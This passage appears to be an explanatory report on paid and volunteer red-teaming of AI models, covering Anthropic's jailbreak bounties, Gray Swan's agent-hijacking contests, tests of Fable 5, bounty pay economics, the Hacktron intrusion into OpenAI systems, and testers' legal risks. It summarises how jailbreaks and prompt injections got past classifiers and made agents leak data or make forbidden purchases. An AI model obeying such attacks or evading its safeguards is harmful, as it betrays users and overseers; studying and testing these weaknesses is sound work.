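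Testers found few flaws, so the ranking of the newer versions is uncertain. Anthropic calls the last version the most robust because testers found flaws in it at the lowest rate. They found one in 198,000 prompts, but would have found only about 1.7 at the third version's rate, so the difference could easily be luck. There is stronger evidence that the newer versions improved on the oldest. Testers found eight high-risk flaws in about 993,000 prompts to the three newer versions, compared with the roughly 19 they would have found at the oldest version's rate.

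A bounty that finds no flaws can be misleading, as a footnote in the paper shows. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak in the third version, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote does not name them. Elsewhere the paper thanks FAR.AI and the British and American governments' testing institutes for attacking various versions.

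Anthropic also found that testers worked more efficiently when it gave them sample questions and the grading rubrics. Volunteers who attack a public product have neither, so they may spend much of their time working out whether an answer is dangerous, or trying to obtain something the company does not consider harmful.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan has run contests on a website called the Arena since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that entrants in the first contest found it relatively easy to jailbreak models from every company. Open models from Chinese developers often took only minutes to jailbreak. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever testers could usually break them within about a day.

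*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 that tested AI agents built on 22 models. In 44 invented situations, the agents had simulated tools to use and rules to follow. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking. They tried, for example, to make the agents leak private information or take a forbidden action such as an illegal purchase. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prizes totalled $171,800.

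Almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. An entrant could make many attempts in one session, and the average success rate per session was 12.7%. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

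The 62,000 successes represent far fewer separate flaws. The prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, so entrants had good reason to reuse whatever worked. The researchers found groups of nearly identical prompts that succeeded across several tasks and models. The tools were also simulated, so nobody lost money or medical records, and a real product might have other protections around the agent.

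The researchers work for Gray Swan and the British institute. Gray Swan sells security testing, so it benefits if agents look unsafe. However, the British institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging, and their experts reviewed disputed decisions after an automatic first assessment.

The contest's most useful result may be its collection of attacks. The researchers kept 4,700 of them as a private test and tried them on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. Most agents broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the others, so a company that pays to test its own agent may find flaws that its competitors also need to know about.

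Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes. Entrants tried to hijack agents through prompt injection, with new scenarios due each week until 2 November. Kahn's article appeared on the opening day, before any results.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models. Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical expertise than tricking a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

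The Arena's chat community still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested. Membership is a poor measure of how many people can hijack an agent, so that number may have fallen even though membership has not. Fredrikson also has a commercial interest in describing skilled testers as scarce, because Gray Swan supplies them. The company invites its best performers to work on real testing projects and runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign NDAs.

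He thinks newcomers can still learn the work. He said an undergraduate without a technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, which should help replace some of the people who have left if the beginners stay long enough to learn to attack agents.

### Tests of the 2026 models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that testers in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief first round of tests.

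SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours, the institute had a jailbreak that worked on single requests for help with finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the approach to tasks with several steps. This was not yet a universal jailbreak, so it does not contradict the bounty's result. But it suggests that 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of what a particularly skilled team could do in two days.

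Another of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests one at a time, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. The British team, however, got past the model's safeguards on single requests soon after it started. Testing a model against known techniques is a useful minimum, since criminals will try those first, but a perfect score may only mean that the company has prepared for those techniques.

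A third partner, Trajectory Labs, took five days to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser using an older model, Opus 4.8, protected by an early version of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said this was not a universal jailbreak either. In its technical report on the model, Anthropic described jailbreaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

After the launch, testers outside these arrangements also reported successes. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed one researcher's claimed jailbreak, saying that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Testers can easily mistake another model's answers for Fable 5's, because Opus 4.8 answers in its place when the classifiers flag a request, although Anthropic tells users when this happens. Reviewers in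 a bounty program would have checked such details before anyone announced a result.

Amazon researchers, not volunteers or bounty hunters, found the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension. At the end of June, Anthropic said it still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It later said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of the next version, Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim because it doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

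Automated testing has found similar results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used software to attack the two models hundreds of thousands of times, trying to get them to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests. Three other AI models then voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most, but not all, of the attacks. Software can test far more requests than people can, but a success on one request is much less serious than a jailbreak that works on nearly all of them.

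Some leading models are much easier to break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report many universal jailbreaks in two of four models. These came from public techniques, so an attacker would not need to discover anything new. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, so its researchers are not typical volunteers. But less experienced people could presumably have tried the same combinations of techniques.

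### Do paid testers find more than unpaid ones?

None of these tests compared paid and unpaid testers on the same system under the same conditions. A fair experiment would take people of similar ability, promise money to half of them at random, and give everyone the same access, time and grading. The existing comparisons mix the effect of pay with differences in these factors.

Anthropic's public challenge came closest to testing whether prize money makes a difference, though by accident. It opened without cash prizes, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. All four successes came after that, as we would expect if money made people work harder, but by then everyone had also had more time. In the later bounty on a similar system, universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find. Someone who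 worked five hours a day from the start would have reached that total on the sixth day, with or without a prize.

Time probably explains much of the difference between hobbyists and serious bounty hunters. Most of the hobbyists interviewed in 2023 spent no more than an afternoon on an attack, and DEF CON's entrants had 50 minutes. Together, the DEF CON turns may have added up to more than the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's everyday version of the classifiers. But the one serious flaw those testers found took 30 hours, and no number of separate 50-minute turns can replace one person working on the same problem for that long. Pay matters because few people can afford to do a week's unpaid work for a company.

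Skill matters as well, and companies can't always recognise it in advance. Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's public challenge passed every level. The first, Valen Tagliabue, had been one of the winners of HackAPrompt two years earlier, so the result was probably not luck. An application form that asked about professional experience might have ruled out the Melbourne lawyer. Open contests let such people prove themselves, and companies can then hire them or invite them to private bounties.

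Experts broke the third version of Anthropic's classifiers, and a British team made quick progress on Fable 5, which suggests that salaried specialists can outdo bounty hunters. Both specialists and bounty hunters had money to gain, so pay alone does not explain the difference. But a bounty hunter who finds nothing usually earns nothing, which makes it risky to spend weeks building automated tools. An institute can pay its staff to build tools and reuse them on the next model. It may also get better access to the system or more help from the company.

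We do not know how often volunteers succeed, because they mostly publish what worked. Anthropic, by contrast, counted the hours that its bounty hunters spent without result. A thousand volunteers could have tried to jailbreak Fable 5 and given up without anyone recording it, and others may have succeeded and told no one. Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak of Grok and reported it with no prospect of a bounty, so outsiders can find serious flaws without a company's money, but we do not know how often they do.

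Most of these tests also counted only the failures that their organisers had chosen in advance. That favours paid testers, who know which failures count and look for them, over people who find something unexpected by chance, as Kevin Roose did with Bing's chatbot.

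## Do the rewards make outside testing worth doing?

Most people who enter a bounty cannot expect to earn a normal wage from it. The company pays only for successful findings, however long the search took. Unlike a salaried employee, a bounty hunter who spends a month on a well-protected model and finds nothing earns nothing for that month. An advertised reward of $50,000 is therefore a poor guide to what testers earn.

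### Expected pay per hour

Take a contest with a single prize, in which all the testers are equally skilled and spend the same amount of time. Each of them can expect to earn, on average:

expected pay per hour = q × B ÷ (n × h)

Here q is the chance that anyone succeeds, B is the prize, n is the number of testers and h is the number of hours each one spends. The numerator, q × B, is what the company expects to pay, and the denominator, n × h, is the total hours of testing it gets.

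To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 testers each spend 40 hours trying to win $50,000, and that there is a 50% chance that one of them will succeed. The company expects to pay $25,000 for 4,000 hours of work, or $6.25 an hour. No tester earns that rate, because either one gets $50,000 or they all get nothing. Each has a 1 in 200 chance of winning. Someone who entered a new contest like this every week would need 139 weeks, or more than two and a half years, to have an even chance of winning at least once.

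Claru's job advertisement offered jailbreakers $55 to $100 an hour. Even at the lowest rate, 4,000 hours would cost $220,000. The bounty is much cheaper because the testers bear the risk of finding nothing. Yet the company offering it also benefits from failed searches. Anthropic's announcement that testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak was impressive because of those unsuccessful hours.

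A company has good reason to want more entrants, but each new entrant lowers the others' pay. The table uses the same $50,000 prize and 40 hours. It assumes that each ordinary tester has the same independent chance of finding a jailbreak, about 0.7%, so there is a 50% chance that at least one of 100 testers finds one.

| Testers | Chance that anyone succeeds | Company expects to pay | Total hours | Expected pay per hour |
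|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary testers | 7% | $3,350 | 400 | $8.37 |
| 100 ordinary testers | 50% | $25,000 | 4,000 | $6.25 |
| 200 ordinary testers | 75% | $37,500 | 8,000 | $4.69 |
| 10 testers chosen for skill | 50% | $25,000 | 400 | $62.50 |

Limiting the number of testers does little to raise ordinary testers' pay. Even with no competition, an ordinary tester could expect only $8.63 an hour, because the prize is too small for such a hard task. Pay approaches a professional rate only when the group is both small and skilled. This gives testers a reason to prefer private bounties, provided that the company can tell from an application form who is skilled.

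### What Anthropic's challenges paid

In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the two advertised prizes came to $30,000, and the entrants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Even if they had known that someone would win each prize, they could have expected only about $8 an hour on average. Anthropic eventually paid $55,000, which raised the average to about $15.

The four winning entrants got $13,750 each on average. If a winner had worked alone for 40 hours, that would come to about $344 an hour. More than 330 other people earned nothing. Many of them can't have joined for the money, since the challenge had no cash prizes when it opened.

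Anthropic's invited bounty of 2024 paid somewhat better, at about $20 an hour ($95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours). Because the hours are uncertain, the average could be between $13 and $29 an hour, and even $29 is only about half of Claru's lowest rate.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some testers are more likely to win than others, which the formula doesn't account for. In the example with 100 testers, suppose one is 20 times as likely to win as each of the others, and the overall chance of success is still 50%. She can expect about $105 an hour, slightly more than Claru's top rate, while the other 99 can expect $5.25 an hour each. The contest therefore pays her well but is a poor use of time for nearly everyone else, if money is all they want. Newcomers may not know which group they belong to until they have tried.

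A losing entrant may still learn something useful. Gray Swan also invites the best performers from its Arena to work on real testing projects, so a contest can be a way to find work. For someone with no formal qualifications, such as the lawyer from Melbourne, that chance may be worth more than the prize.

A tester can build a reputation only on work that other people can see. The private jailbreak bounties offer high rewards but require testers to keep their work secret. A tester who finds nothing gets no money and has nothing to publish, while a volunteer who posts an interesting flaw might attract some attention.

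### Who earns from software bounties?

Security bounties have no single winner, so a hunter has more than one chance to be paid, but most people who sign up still seem to earn little. OpenAI's first bounty attracted over 4,500 hackers in 2023, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. By late March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded 409 bugs, fewer than one for every ten of those hackers. Some people must have found several bugs, so the share who earned anything is probably smaller. But many may have signed up out of curiosity and hardly looked.

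Based on the totals Brown and Jaycox gave, Google's AI bounties paid an average of about $360 per report in their first year, counting rejected reports. That would be $45 an hour if a report took a hunter one eight-hour day, or $15 an hour if it took three.

Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens interviewed bounty hunters for *Bounty Everything* (2022), a report from the research institute Data & Society. They describe bounty hunting as gig work done by people around the world. Companies pay for each bug, on terms that vary widely, and hunters have neither the job security nor the inside access of a company's own security staff.

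In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues concluded from data on bounty programmes that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Companies therefore benefit from attracting many researchers, who benefit from moving between programmes. The chance of finding a bug also falls as a programme gets older, by an estimated 60% or so each time its age increases tenfold. Bugs found later pay more on average, but new programmes still draw researchers away from old ones.

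Experienced hunters will therefore try to arrive early. They have many chances, because AI companies release new models and features every few months, and each release may bring flaws that nobody has looked for. This favours full-time hunters, who can drop other work at short notice more easily than people with day jobs.

### $6,500 for reaching OpenAI's internal code

A bug hunter may find an extremely serious flaw and still earn far less than the advertised maximum. In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached one of the company's internal code repositories. *Hacking OpenAI*, published under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), gives a detailed timeline.

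The team began examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum on 23 July. Early on 25 July, they gained control of the forum, which is hosted by another company, Discourse. They reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd a few hours later. That afternoon, they used a weakness in OpenAI's own login system to reach employees' accounts, proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code as proof, and stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report.

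OpenAI paid them $6,500 on 1 September, more than five weeks later. That was no more than the largest payment Fortune (2023) listed in the first days of OpenAI's bounty program, although the program's maximum reward had since risen fivefold.

OpenAI explained that its rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum, so the reward was only for the flaw in its own login system. The exclusion is reasonable because the forum belonged partly to Discourse, and a company that paid generously for attacks on its suppliers would encourage people to break into systems it has no right to offer as targets. But a criminal would have ignored that boundary. The login flaw put employees' accounts at risk because someone could reach it from the forum, so a reward that excludes the forum may understate the danger to OpenAI. The Hacker News notes that OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, which makes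 it hard for outsiders to judge the amount.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that the researchers spent just under $3,000 on AI models, which leaves about $3,500 for the three of them. If each worked ten hours a day from 23 to 25 July, they earned about $39 an hour. This estimate doesn't account for the months they had already spent studying AI companies' systems or the chance that they would find nothing.

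They also had bad luck with the timing. Their reward was about a month too old for the top-up that Pogorelec reported in November.

But Hacktron, as a business, gained more than the reward. The forum used an image-processing component common in other software, and rootxharsh and colleagues later found the same weakness at Slack, Meta and elsewhere. Their account of the break-in also advertises the firm's skills. On 6 November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). That work may well be worth more to the firm than the bounty. A student who found the same flaw would have had more use for the $6,500 but less chance of turning the discovery into a business relationship.

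### Should companies try to outbid criminals?

A person who finds a way into a company's internal code could sell it instead of reporting it. Higher rewards for reporting make selling less tempting. The company does not need to match the criminals' price, because a seller on the black market risks prison, cannot sue a buyer who refuses to pay, and may feel responsible for what the buyer does. Many testers would not sell to criminals at any price, but higher rewards may persuade them to spend more time looking for flaws.

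A reward also doesn't guarantee that the finder will tell only the company. Someone could sell a jailbreak to criminals and then report it for the reward. The company would still gain, because it could fix the flaw and make the criminals' purchase worthless. But if another jailbreak is easy to find, the criminals will soon have a replacement. Outbidding criminals makes the most sense for flaws that are rare, dangerous and fixable.

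The certainty of a reward may matter to researchers as well as its size. Maillart and his co-authors argued that bounty platforms could make the black market less attractive by reducing researchers' uncertainty about being paid. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) replaced the ranges in its reward table with a fixed sum for each level of severity, saying that ranges had left researchers unsure what to expect. A hunter might reasonably prefer a definite $10,000 to a promise of "up to" $30,000. If so, jailbreak bounties that keep their grading rubrics secret are less attractive than those with predictable rewards.

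### The cost of cheap reports

AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write a plausible report, so people risk much less time by sending one. The formula shows why so many now do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone uses a chatbot to write a report in six minutes, and that it has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender can expect to earn $50 an hour without knowing anything about security. If the company needs an hour to check each report, it spends 100 hours for every one it accepts, ten times as long as the senders spent writing them.

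Open-source projects were among the first to stop paying for bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its bounty payments at the end of January 2026 because fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had been legitimate, so reviewers had to read more than 20 to find a real flaw. Ending payments removes the financial incentive to submit worthless reports, but it also leaves careful researchers unpaid.

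Soon afterwards, the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on that funding and stopped paying rewards, though it still accepts reports. HackerOne said that AI was helping people find more flaws, and faster, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Volunteer maintainers may therefore get too many reports to handle even when the flaws are real.

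Google tightened the rules of its programme for open-source software in March 2026. The policy quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) demands better proof, though the article describes the change as a ban on AI-generated reports, some of which had invented details about how to trigger a flaw. According to daily.dev, a reporter can supply that proof by reproducing the flaw with a standard testing tool or by getting a repair accepted into the software. A demand for proof is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, since nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a report. It also makes more work for honest researchers, some of whom can find a flaw but don't know the code well enough to repair it.

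Google then lowered some payments for Chrome, where it now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It also raised the top reward for Android to $1.5 million. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) explains the changes as a way to direct people towards complex flaws that AI still has trouble finding. Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, its record year, so it seems to be shifting money from some findings that have become easier to those that remain difficult, rather than cutting costs.

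Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed $12.5 million to help open-source projects with the extra work of sorting AI-generated reports, according to daily.dev. The money will go towards AI tools for the maintainers. The tools will help a great deal if they reject false reports quickly, but maintainers will still have to understand and repair each real flaw.

### Two classes of bounty hunter at GitHub

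GitHub kept its public bug bounty open but cut the rewards. Its permanent private programme now pays three to four times as much as the public one for a flaw of the same severity.

| Severity | Public reward | Reward in the private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub used to pay anyone who reported a critical flaw $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub then cut public rewards by at least half at every level, but honoured the old terms for reports received before 27 July.

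To join GitHub's private programme, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who qualifies through low-severity findings may have earned as little as $1,750 by then. GitHub has told researchers that they don't earn more by submitting more, and it allows newcomers at most four reports until they have a good enough record on HackerOne.

The limit makes sense for reviewers, because each newcomer can now waste only a little of their time. But a newcomer whose reports succeeded one time in six, as in the first year of Google's AI bounties, would have a 48% chance of failing on all four attempts. Low public rewards also make the early attempts less worthwhile, when newcomers know least about how good they are.

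GitHub had already raised its standards in the spring. Reports must include a working demonstration of what an attacker could do, and researchers can use AI if they check its output. GitHub announced that it rewards minor findings with branded merchandise instead of cash when they lead to an improvement but pose no significant risk. It also holds users responsible for what they choose to give an AI tool, so reporting a prompt injection hidden in that material generally earns nothing. A prompt injection specialist would do better to test products from OpenAI or Google, which both pay for some reports of hijacked agents.

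### AI as a competitor

Bounty hunters also have to compete with AI systems that look for flaws. Dataconomy (2025) reported that an AI agent called Xbow had reached the top of HackerOne's worldwide leaderboard by August 2025. In a separate hacking contest, five of eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, while about 12% of the human teams solved all 20. The best people were still ahead, but a bounty hunter of average skill already had good reason to worry that an AI would report a bug first.

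AI companies now use AI to search their own products for flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal model that tries prompt injections and adjusts each attempt based on the last response, much as a human tester would. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks. Another OpenAI tool, Codex Security, examined 1.2 million changes to other organisations' code in about a month and found 10,561 high-severity issues, according to The Hacker News. Some of those organisations presumably run bounties, and an outsider who later reports a flaw the tool has already found will earn nothing.

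When a company removes the easy flaws first, the remaining ones take outsiders longer to find. In the formula, q falls and h rises, so the pay per hour drops unless the company increases B. OpenAI's higher rewards of November 2026 fit this pattern, though they do not prove that it was the reason. Outsiders remain useful when they bring a different approach. The day before Pogorelec reported the new rewards, OpenAI said that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its own teams, using OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. This suggests that OpenAI does not think its models can do the job by themselves.

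### Who gets to use the best tools?

Hacktron's success shows how much AI can help an outside tester. But testing now takes money as well as time, and the tester has to spend that money before she knows whether she will earn any. In the earlier example, each of the 100 testers could expect $250 from the contest, so anyone who spent more than that on AI would expect to lose money. If $100 worth of AI cut the work from 40 hours to four, and nothing else changed, the expected pay after paying for the AI would rise to $37.50 an hour. Whether AI makes bounty hunting worthwhile depends on how much time it saves and whether the other testers have it too.

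Most outsiders can't use some of the best tools. In July 2026, Anthropic listed bug bounties, penetration testing and red teaming among the activities it expected Fable 5's safeguards to block until it could limit them to "known good actors". It called these activities "high-risk dual use" because a bounty hunter and a criminal do much the same things and differ only in permission and purpose. The model is still allowed to look for flaws that other models can already find, though Anthropic said it also blocks many of those requests.

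This conflicts with what bounties now require. GitHub wants a working demonstration with every report, but Fable 5's safeguards also block users from developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. A hunter might find a weakness with the model's help and then have to prove it by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing can use the less restricted Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software before bounty hunters do.

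OpenAI also gives its strongest security models to people it has approved. It says the security firms in its partner programme can use them for red teaming and for finding flaws in their customers' systems. In November 2026, *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that finds exploitable flaws, develops repairs and is trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This training could be especially helpful to outside testers, who could lose their reward if an AI agent breaks a bounty's rules. OpenAI planned to give more trusted defenders access to the model.

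Approval does not always require belonging to a large company. In April 2026, OpenAI said it was extending an earlier scheme to thousands of individuals who had confirmed their identity. OpenAI also offers $1 billion in credits that defenders can apply for, according to its *Daybreak* security products page. The credits don't pay for anyone's time, only for AI use, but they could cover a small team for the sort of AI bill that took almost half of Hacktron's reward.

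These restrictions have a sound purpose, because thieves could also use a model that writes exploits for bounty hunters. But they favour testers who already have a record or an employer to vouch for them, as GitHub's private programme does. A talented beginner now faces lower public rewards and fewer chances to submit a report, and may have to work with weaker tools than her competitors.

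## What legal risks do outside testers run?

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is much more likely to lose her account than to end up in court. AI companies have suspended people for testing their models, but there is no widely reported case of a company suing or a prosecutor charging someone who jailbroke a chatbot in good faith, though the law could permit both. Testers who break into computer systems or try to get a model to produce illegal images run greater risks.

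### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the chatbot maker Inflection and the image generator Midjourney all prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. If a tester breaks a company's terms, the company can close the account, often without giving a reason, or sue for breach of contract.

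Contract claims can succeed even when hacking laws don't apply. In 2022, a US court found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying members' public profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. But hiQ had built a business on the copied data. If a tester only gets a chatbot to write something forbidden, the chatbot's maker would have trouble proving that it lost any money.

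Banning a tester costs a company much less than suing one. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions for public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how careful the testing was or how many people lost their accounts.

The paper describes what happened to one of its co-authors, the artist Reid Southen. He found that Midjourney would produce images very close to copyrighted films, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the suspensions could cost a tester hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. Its terms warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost Midjourney money, "we're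 going to come find You and collect that money from You".

OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, according to the same paper, but in September 2024 it sent warnings to people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One went to Marco Figueroa, who paid other people for jailbreaks as the head of 0DIN, the bounty programme for AI flaws.

A banned researcher can lose more than one experiment, because she may need the same account for all her other work. In informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues held with others in the field, researchers described delaying projects, sharing results only with close contacts and choosing safer topics. Many preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own computers, where nobody could suspend their access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these discussions left out people who had been too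 worried to start such research. The discussions also left out people who had never worried about it, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fear is.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating a break-in can count towards that sum.

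For years, it was unclear whether people exceeded their authorised access just by breaking a website's rules. The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The court ruled six to three that this did not violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter the database whatever his motive. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them, such as a file or a database, but not by misusing a part that is open to them.

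A chatbot's users are allowed to send it prompts, so a jailbreaker could argue that her access was authorized. The company might reply that its safety classifier restricts access and that she got around it. Her best answer is that the classifier only screens what the model writes and doesn't guard a file or anyone's account. Her argument seems the stronger one for most jailbreaks, but *Van Buren* does not settle the matter, and the court expressly left open whether only a technical barrier can restrict access or a contract can too.

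Prompt injection is riskier. A tester who hijacks a stranger's AI agent and makes it forward his e-mail has obtained information from an account she had no right to enter, just as if she had stolen his password. She can avoid most of this risk by attacking an agent connected to her own test account.

A tester also takes a greater risk if she continues after a company tells her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook withdrew permission by letter. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore carry more legal risk than the jailbreak that led to the ban.

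Longpre and colleagues say that the legal risks "are not theoretical", but their examples of people targeted under the CFAA come from conventional security research. Their example from generative AI is a copyright lawsuit in which the *New York Times* used ChatGPT's answers as evidence against OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI made this allegation in its defence and did not bring a claim under the CFAA. The allegation could still worry a researcher who had used similar methods and couldn't afford the newspaper's lawyers.

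In December 2024, Microsoft brought claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against a group that was plainly not testing in good faith. It accused the group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI image service, bypassing the safeguards with purpose-built software and selling access to others. The stolen credentials made this a much easier case to bring than one against a tester using her own account.

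### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use what she learns primarily to make people safer. Someone who finds a flaw and threatens to reveal it unless the company pays her does not qualify. The department also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

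The policy is broader than a company's own promise because it applies even if the computer's owner hasn't agreed to the test. But it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It is also unclear whether the policy covers a jailbreak that makes a model write racist jokes, since that may not be a "security flaw". Longpre and colleagues had to extend the department's definition for their own proposal to cover any unwanted behaviour that a company's rules prohibit.

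### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, even if the copyright owner cannot prove a loss. A violation is a crime if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Bounty hunters work for money, so they have more reason than hobbyists to make sure they have permission.

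The section probably doesn't apply to most jailbreaks. A model's code may be a copyrighted work, but a person who talks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question doesn't see the code. The company would have a stronger case against someone who extracted the model's files or got past a lock on protected text.

The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Security researchers already have one for testing devices they lawfully acquired, or systems whose owners agreed to the testing. This helps someone who examines an AI program on her own computer, but not someone who probes a company's servers without permission.

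In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner both supported the idea (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024). The Copyright Office refused in October 2024, finding that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own online services, not from section 1201. It recognised that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

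The refusal was a limited setback for testers, who needed the exemption less than they had thought if section 1201 was not the main obstacle to their work. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing their accounts, and Klyman and colleagues had warned before the decision that even with one, testers would face possible liability under the CFAA. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next round of rulemaking is due to end.

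### Content that is illegal to create

In the United States, it is generally legal to possess text about how weapons work, but federal law bans producing or possessing images of child sexual abuse, including computer-generated images that look real, and makes no exception for red teaming. A person charged with possession has a defence if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but this would not protect someone who deliberately generated them. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company's promise not to sue cannot protect a tester from criminal charges.

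In 2024, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using an image generator to make obscene pictures of children and sending some to a minor. He was not a tester, and a prosecutor might well decline to charge someone who was. But the penalties are so severe that few testers would want to rely on a prosecutor's judgement. Outsiders therefore have good reason not to test image generators for one of their most harmful abuses.

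Britain has proposed a way around this problem. Its ban on making indecent images of children also covers AI-generated ones. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce such images. Without that authorisation, they can act only after the images have appeared. Volunteers would still have no protection, however careful they were, because testers would need official approval. That seems right for this subject, since a general exception for anyone who claimed to be testing would give offenders an excuse.

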